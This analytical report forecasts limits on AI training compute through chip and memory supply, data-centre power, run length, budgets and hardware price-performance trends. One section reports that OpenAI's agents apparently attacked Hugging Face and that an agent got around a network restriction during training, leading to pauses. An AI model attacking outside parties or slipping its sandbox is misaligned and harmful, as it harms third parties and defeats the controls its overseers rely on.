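Memory is the best-documented bottleneck in chip production. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Three companies supply nearly all the world's memory, and one of them, Samsung, expects the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027, as Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports. Advanced packaging, the other bottleneck in Dean's forecast, is the factory step that joins the memory to the processor.

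Chip output can still rise quickly. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. Google's gain may have left other companies with fewer chips, because TPUs need the same kind of memory as Nvidia's chips.

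Chip supply is a much weaker limit on a single run. If training compute kept growing 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest run in January 2030 would use about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Doing that in nine months at 35% utilisation would take about 85 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, that would be only about a tenth of all the chips sold by then. Chip supply would limit companies sooner, in about 2029, based on the earlier calculation of the two leaders' share of the world's chips.

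### Power and sites

Epoch AI reports that some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity each by the end of 2026, about three times what OpenAI had a year earlier. It also reports that OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, going from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts in one year would cost about $250 billion, a third of what the four large cloud companies plan to spend on everything in 2026.

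Electricity is fairly cheap compared with the hardware. Running a one-gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year, so doubling all its operating costs would add only about a tenth to the total cost over five years. Developers can afford expensive power, but getting it soon enough is harder. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so work on sites needed by the end of 2028 has to start by the end of 2026. Grid connections are one source of delay. In June 2026, the American energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

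The size of the largest site matters more for a single run. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, which amounts to growth of about 2.2× a year. The most that Colossus 2 could do in nine months, at 35% utilisation, is:

1.5 × 10⁶ chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

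A run that started there in December 2026 would end in September 2027, when the trend of 5× growth a year from Grok 4 would reach 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A nine-month run on all of Hyperion would end in October 2028 with 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third of the trend value for that date. An 8-bit number format could double these totals, but the trend itself doubles in five months. So from about the second half of 2027, no single known site could support a run that keeps up with the trend, even if one developer used all of it.

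Developers can avoid this limit by training across several sites, which Epoch AI allowed for in its 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030. Epoch AI found power and chip production to be the tightest limits, expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and judged a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030. The largest sites have since come close to one gigawatt, with more than three years to go. The 5× trend would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029, but if the largest site kept growing 2.2× a year after Hyperion, a nine-month run on one site would reach that size only in early 2031. The 2024 forecast therefore still looks achievable, but probably only for a developer that can link its sites.

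### The length of a run

Training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The nine-month limit on this growth exists because a developer commits to the chips and methods available when it starts a run, and it could start with better ones if it waited.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. A run of L years has to start L years before that date. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, the effective compute of the run is proportional to:

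L × e^(−rL)

The first factor is the extra training time, and the second is the loss from starting with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1 ÷ r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×, so:

r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and L = 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

If the current trend continues, runs will reach this length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI excludes growing budgets from the calculation, arguing that a developer can add newly bought chips partway through a run. Including them would shorten the best length.

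The best length for a training run depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, the best length is under five months, and some runs have already lasted longer. At the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured in pre-training, it is sixteen months. With Epoch AI's inputs, six-month and twelve-month runs both achieve about 94% of the best result, and an eighteen-month run achieves 70%. A developer therefore gains almost nothing by extending a run from six months to twelve, although doing so doubles the FLOP count and the cost.

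If run length stops growing and everything else continues, growth in training compute falls from 5× to about 3.6× a year, and growth in the cost of a run falls from 3.5× to 2.5×. To keep the old pace, developers would have to expand their clusters 1.4× faster each year, so they would reach the limits on chips, sites and money sooner.

### Runs that developers chose to delay

In 2026, developers held back some training they could afford. OpenAI found in July that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and resumed it two weeks later. OpenAI says it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around a network restriction during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models.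 Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses have had little visible effect on the trend. By mid-November, Epoch AI was testing newer models from the same two companies, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. A pause of a few weeks delays every date in this section by a few weeks, and a pause would have to last about a year to matter as much as the other limits.

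Neither company has a strong reason to stop for that long on its own. On thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Much of its compute also costs the same whether it trains models or not. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported in September that about 80% of the spending Anthropic then expected was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. But as long as customers want more compute than the company has, it could pause training and earn more in the short term by using the chips to serve them, so a pause would cost less than it appears from the contracts.

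An industry-wide agreement or a law could still hold back training runs for much longer than a chip shortage would. The events of 2026 are too few to estimate when that might happen or how likely it is.

### The order of the limits

| Limit | Level in late 2026 | Growth | When it binds | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips and finished data centres | Demand exceeds supply | 2.5× a year in new computing capacity | Already, and more tightly by about 2029 | A company's total compute |
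| Length of a run | About 7.5 months on trend | 1.4× a year | 2027 (2025 to 2029) | The largest run |
| Largest single site | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | About 2.2× a year | Second half of 2027 | A run on one site |
| Cloud companies' capital | $720–740 billion a year | 1.7× to 1.8× a year | About 2028 | A company's total compute |
| 1% of American GDP | $2–3 billion of about $310 billion | 2.4× to 3.5× a year | 2030 to 2033 | The largest run |

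Supply is the first limit on a company's total compute, and run length is probably the first limit on its largest run. A developer will very likely reach several other limits before the last one, which is the only budget ceiling of the kind Cotra proposed. This part of the ranking is fairly secure, because a run at 1% of GDP would cost about a hundred times as much as today's, and the clusters, sites and loans it needs would have to grow for years beyond anything now planned.

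Whether chips or money will be the tighter limit in 2028 is close to a guess. Each depends on the other, because memory makers and builders expand when customers sign long contracts, and customers can sign only if lenders trust them. If revenue keeps tripling, money stays available and chips remain the tighter limit. If revenue falls short of expectations for a few quarters, money could become the tighter limit within months, and the chip shortage would turn into a surplus.

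## How fast compute grows once budgets stop outpacing the economy

Once the leading developer's budget grows only as fast as the economy, the compute in its largest run depends on two yearly growth factors:

growth in training compute = growth in GDP × growth in FLOP per dollar

If the economy grows 2% a year, the first factor is only 1.02. Growth in compute therefore depends almost entirely on how fast AI hardware gets cheaper relative to its performance, and estimates of that rate range from under 30% to about 50% a year.

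### What a dollar of AI hardware buys

The highest of the recent estimates is Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%), which means performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. It covers 24 kinds of chip and weights each by its sales:

performance per dollar in a quarter = total speed of all chips sold ÷ total price of all chips sold

Speed here is adjusted for number format, as described earlier, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The table gives the average for selected quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's sales data and scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

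| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell chips' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, the average rose only about 6% a year because buyers spent most of their money on the same chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled within a year as they switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. In the last quarter of 2025, with the switch nearly complete, the average rose only about 2% from the previous quarter.

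This trend is fragile because it is fitted to a single jump. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. Epoch AI's interval reflects how twelve quarters scatter around a line and can't show whether the next generation, Rubin, will bring as large a jump. Rubin had started shipping by autumn 2026, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

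The 49% figure changes little with the mix of chips. The Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately give about 48%. Leaving out the H20, a weaker chip designed for China with a third of the H100's value for money, gives about 51%. The rate is also similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of just under 50% a year.

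### Why earlier estimates were lower

Epoch AI's earlier figures for leading data-centre hardware were about 30% and 37% a year. The 30% figure comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*.

Part of the difference comes from what each price includes. For its earlier series, Epoch AI divided the cost of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server by eight, while the new study counts only the chip. A developer has to pay for the whole server, so the older method is closer to the cost of a training run, of which chips account for 44%. If chips become 49% more cost-effective in a year and everything else in the run becomes 30% more cost-effective, the total cost of each operation falls to 0.44 ÷ 1.49 + 0.56 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.73 of what it was, so FLOP per dollar rises by about 38%.

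A sales-weighted average also rises whenever buyers move to better-value chips, even if those chips have been on sale for some time. In a 2022 Epoch AI study of 470 graphics chips released since 2006, the chips that AI researchers used improved by about 40% a year, compared with 33% for the whole group. Epoch AI suspected that some of the difference came from researchers choosing better chips. Buyers do gain from switching, but switching stops raising the average once everyone has done it.

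The older studies also measured the speed of 32-bit arithmetic, so they missed most of the benefit of tensor cores, circuits that Nvidia added in 2017 to do many multiplications and additions in one step. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) includes tensor cores and finds that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year between the mid-2000s and 2025, doubling every 1.43 years. Epoch AI gives only 36% a year for 16-bit speed, counting tensor cores as an additional improvement. But the 2026 paper also finds that release prices rose 15% a year, doubling about every five years, so performance per dollar rose about 41% a year (1.62 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.41).

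| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best-value graphics chip each month, 32-bit | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All graphics chips, 32-bit | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Chips used for machine learning, 32-bit | 39% |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre hardware | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 16-bit (implied) | 41% |
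| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chips weighted by sales, adjusted for number format | 49% |

About 40% is probably a better guess for the full cost of a run than either 30% or 49%. It is also close to the 1.4× a year by which FLOP per dollar rose between GPT-3 and Grok 4. But all these figures compare theoretical peak speeds, so they leave out any change in utilisation.

### The pace after the ceiling

If budgets grow only as fast as the economy, at 2% a year, and compute efficiency improves by 49% a year, training compute would grow by 1.02 × 1.49 ≈ 1.52× a year. At that rate, it would take ln 100 ÷ ln 1.52 ≈ 11 years to grow 100-fold.

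| Yearly gain in FLOP per dollar | Growth in compute | Doubling time | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.69× | 16 months | 9 years |
| 49% | 1.52× | 20 months | 11 years |
| 40% | 1.43× | 23 months | 13 years |
| 30% | 1.33× | 2.5 years | 16 years |
| 20% | 1.22× | 3.4 years | 23 years |
| Recent trend, with budgets still rising | 5× | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |

Once budgets grow no faster than the economy, an increase in compute that recently took less than three years would take more than a decade. The wait differs by about five years depending on whether hardware improves by 30% or 49% a year, while economic growth of 3% instead of 2% shortens it by only a few months. Economic growth would matter much more if AI sped it up dramatically. Cotra's figure of 1.36× a year after spending reaches its ceiling is near the bottom of the range.

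The 20% row is a pessimistic case. Epoch AI reports that chips' raw operations per second rose about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and shorter number formats added further gains. If developers had only that raw improvement, and chip prices stopped rising, compute would take more than two decades to grow 100-fold.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth would mean for AI's abilities. They used a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a software task can be, in human working time, for an AI system to complete it half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. In their model, better algorithms come mainly from experiments, so when compute slows, algorithmic progress slows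 with it:

future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, the slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For AI that can complete them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

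At the post-ceiling pace of 1.52× a year, the time horizon would double roughly every 20 months. Extending it tenfold would take about five and a half years, compared with just under two at the 2019–2025 pace. But Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that AI systems doing research could not speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. The main experimental support for the model comes from two families of AI models, in which the benefit of extra compute seemed to level off slightly at the largest sizes. A compute slowdown could therefore matter less than projected if AI takes over research, or more if the returns to compute are falling.

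### How long chips can keep getting cheaper

The rows with slow growth assume that hardware improves steadily for one or two decades, but some of the past gains can't recur.

Shorter number formats are the clearest example. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 in about nine years, which on its own let a chip perform four to eight times as many operations per second. That raised plain FLOP counts by 17% to 26% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that such gains are unlikely to continue. Epoch AI's 49% figure excludes this gain, so it doesn't have to fall when the gain ends.

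Epoch AI's adjustment does not remove the gain from the specialised circuits called tensor cores. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), an H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about 15 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits should only double the speed, and tensor cores account for most of the remaining factor of about seven. They therefore inflate the measured improvement from the P100, which had none, to the GB300. They affect the trend since 2023 much less, because the Nvidia chips that dominated sales in those years already had them.

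Chips also can't keep getting bigger, because the machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at a time. Nvidia's largest chips had nearly reached that limit. With Blackwell, Nvidia began joining two pieces of silicon in one package. This makes each chip faster but takes more silicon, so most of the extra speed costs extra money. Smaller pieces do reduce waste, because a manufacturing defect ruins less silicon.

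Slow improvement in memory also limits compute growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and speed doubled only about every 3.3 years, or grew roughly 23% a year. If calculation keeps improving faster than memory, chips will spend more time waiting for data, and developers will get a smaller share of their peak performance. Engineers can partly compensate by designing better systems. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6×. The 4.6× figure is for running finished models, though, so it is weak evidence about training.

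The purchase price also excludes electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* notes for its own series. Electricity is unlikely to change the trend much, because it makes up only 9% of the cost of a run, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar.

Manufacturers now work at close to the scale of individual atoms, so they can't shrink transistors forever. It is hard to predict when this will stop compute from getting cheaper, because better designs, packaging and factories can also lower the cost of an operation. Cotra guessed that compute per dollar would stop improving at about a million times what Grok 4's developer got. Hardware would take 35 years to reach that limit if compute per dollar grew 49% a year, and 53 years if it grew 30% a year.

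The spending boom may have helped chips improve. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's study rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, which gave designers and manufacturers far more money for research. Once budgets stop outpacing the economy, that money would grow much more slowly. From 2006 to 2021, before most of the boom, performance per dollar improved by about 33% a year. This is a reason to expect long-run improvement closer to 30% a year than 49%. Newer chips may also be harder to improve with the same amount of research.

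### Why growth would fade gradually

Even if spending suddenly stopped growing, growth in the world's computing capacity would slow gradually over several years, because new chips add to the old ones.

Suppose the capacity that companies buy has been growing 2.5× a year. If they buy one unit this year, they bought 0.4 units last year, 0.16 the year before, and so on. If all these chips are still running, the total is:

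1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 units

If companies freeze their spending at this year's level while performance per dollar keeps improving 49% a year, they can buy 1.49 times as much compute next year as this year, and 1.49² ≈ 2.22 times as much the year after.

| Years after the freeze | Capacity bought that year | Total installed | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.5× |
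| 1 | 1.49 | 3.16 | 1.9× |
| 2 | 2.22 | 5.38 | 1.7× |
| 3 | 3.31 | 8.68 | 1.6× |
| 5 | 7.34 | 20.96 | 1.5× |

Annual growth in installed capacity approaches 1.49× but never falls below it as long as chips keep improving at that rate. The gradual slowdown makes total capacity at most 1.8 times what it would be if growth dropped to 1.49× immediately, which is equivalent to about a year and a half of growth at the new pace. If hardware improves only 30% a year, installed capacity grows 1.8×, 1.6× and 1.5× in the first three years and approaches 1.3×.

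Companies do retire old chips. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, though companies keep using many chips for other work after that. If companies instead switched off every chip after four years, growth would be almost the same in the first three years and would reach 1.49× in the fourth.

This describes the world's total, and a single developer could grow faster for a while by taking a larger share.

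### When compute gets more expensive to rent

A training budget buys compute at the market price, which can rise even as chips become cheaper to make. If new chips offer 49% more performance per dollar each year, the rent on an old chip should fall by about a third annually. The 2026 shortage instead raised rents by about 30%, to nearly twice the level implied by the hardware trend. A developer who spent the same amount renting the same kind of chip would get 23% less compute than a year earlier.

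The case for a much larger increase starts from wages. Suppose an AI model running on one H100 all year could do the work of a software engineer who costs $250,000 a year. At $2.50 an hour, the chip rents for about $22,000 a year, so an employer could pay about eleven times that and break even. If many employers did so, they would bid up the price of compute, and developers training new models would have to pay the higher price too.

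A tenfold rise in prices would cancel almost six years of hardware progress at 49% a year. If that rise were spread over five years, prices would increase about 58% a year, faster than chips were improving. A training budget that grew 2% a year would then buy about 4% less compute each year.

A rent of $250,000 a year would be hard to sustain. An owner would recover the cost of an H100, including its share of the server and network, in about eleven weeks. Investors would pay for more chip factories, and chipmakers and memory suppliers would raise their prices to take part of the profit. But new factories take about two years to build, so rents could stay very high for a few years. Wages would also soon stop being a good guide to the price, because the value of an extra software engineer would probably fall once millions of chips could do the job.

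It also matters whose spending has stopped growing, because users' total rent is the rent per chip times the number of chips. At $2.50 an hour, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would rent for about $440 billion a year. In the frozen-spending example, installed capacity grows 12.6-fold in five years. If the price of a given amount of compute also rose tenfold, users would be paying about $55 trillion a year, roughly half of today's world output. They couldn't pay that much if all spending on AI grew only as fast as an ordinary economy.

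If AI spending as a whole levels off, rental prices should fall quickly. With total rent constant and capacity growing 1.9× in the first year, the average price would fall by nearly half. A developer at its budget ceiling would be worse off if only training budgets leveled off while businesses kept paying more to use AI. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so other users could set the price. A developer that owned its chips would avoid the higher rent, but it would give up more revenue each time it used them for training instead of renting them out or serving customers.

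### Whether suppliers' margins would fall

Epoch AI's price data also suggest how much buyers could gain if chip suppliers earned less. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, and Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

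If competition lowered Nvidia's prices enough to close the whole gap, a developer that buys from Nvidia would get a one-off gain equal to about 2.3 years of progress at 49% a year. Spread over five years, this would multiply its annual compute growth by 1.2. If its compute would otherwise grow 1.33× a year, it would grow about 1.6× a year for those five years, then 1.33× again. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since some of the gap reflects differences in design and Nvidia would still need to make a profit.

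Margins would probably fall if demand stopped accelerating, because suppliers that had expanded for a boom would have to compete for a steadier flow of orders. Google and its partner Broadcom have already begun selling TPUs to outside customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's performance lead, though not enough to threaten its market dominance. Nvidia also relies on TSMC alone to make its most advanced chips, and on the three large memory makers. If those suppliers kept their prices high, much of the saving would not reach developers.

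Lower margins could also slow later progress by leaving Nvidia less to spend on research. Google DeepMind, which mostly uses its parent company's chips, would gain little from the price cut.
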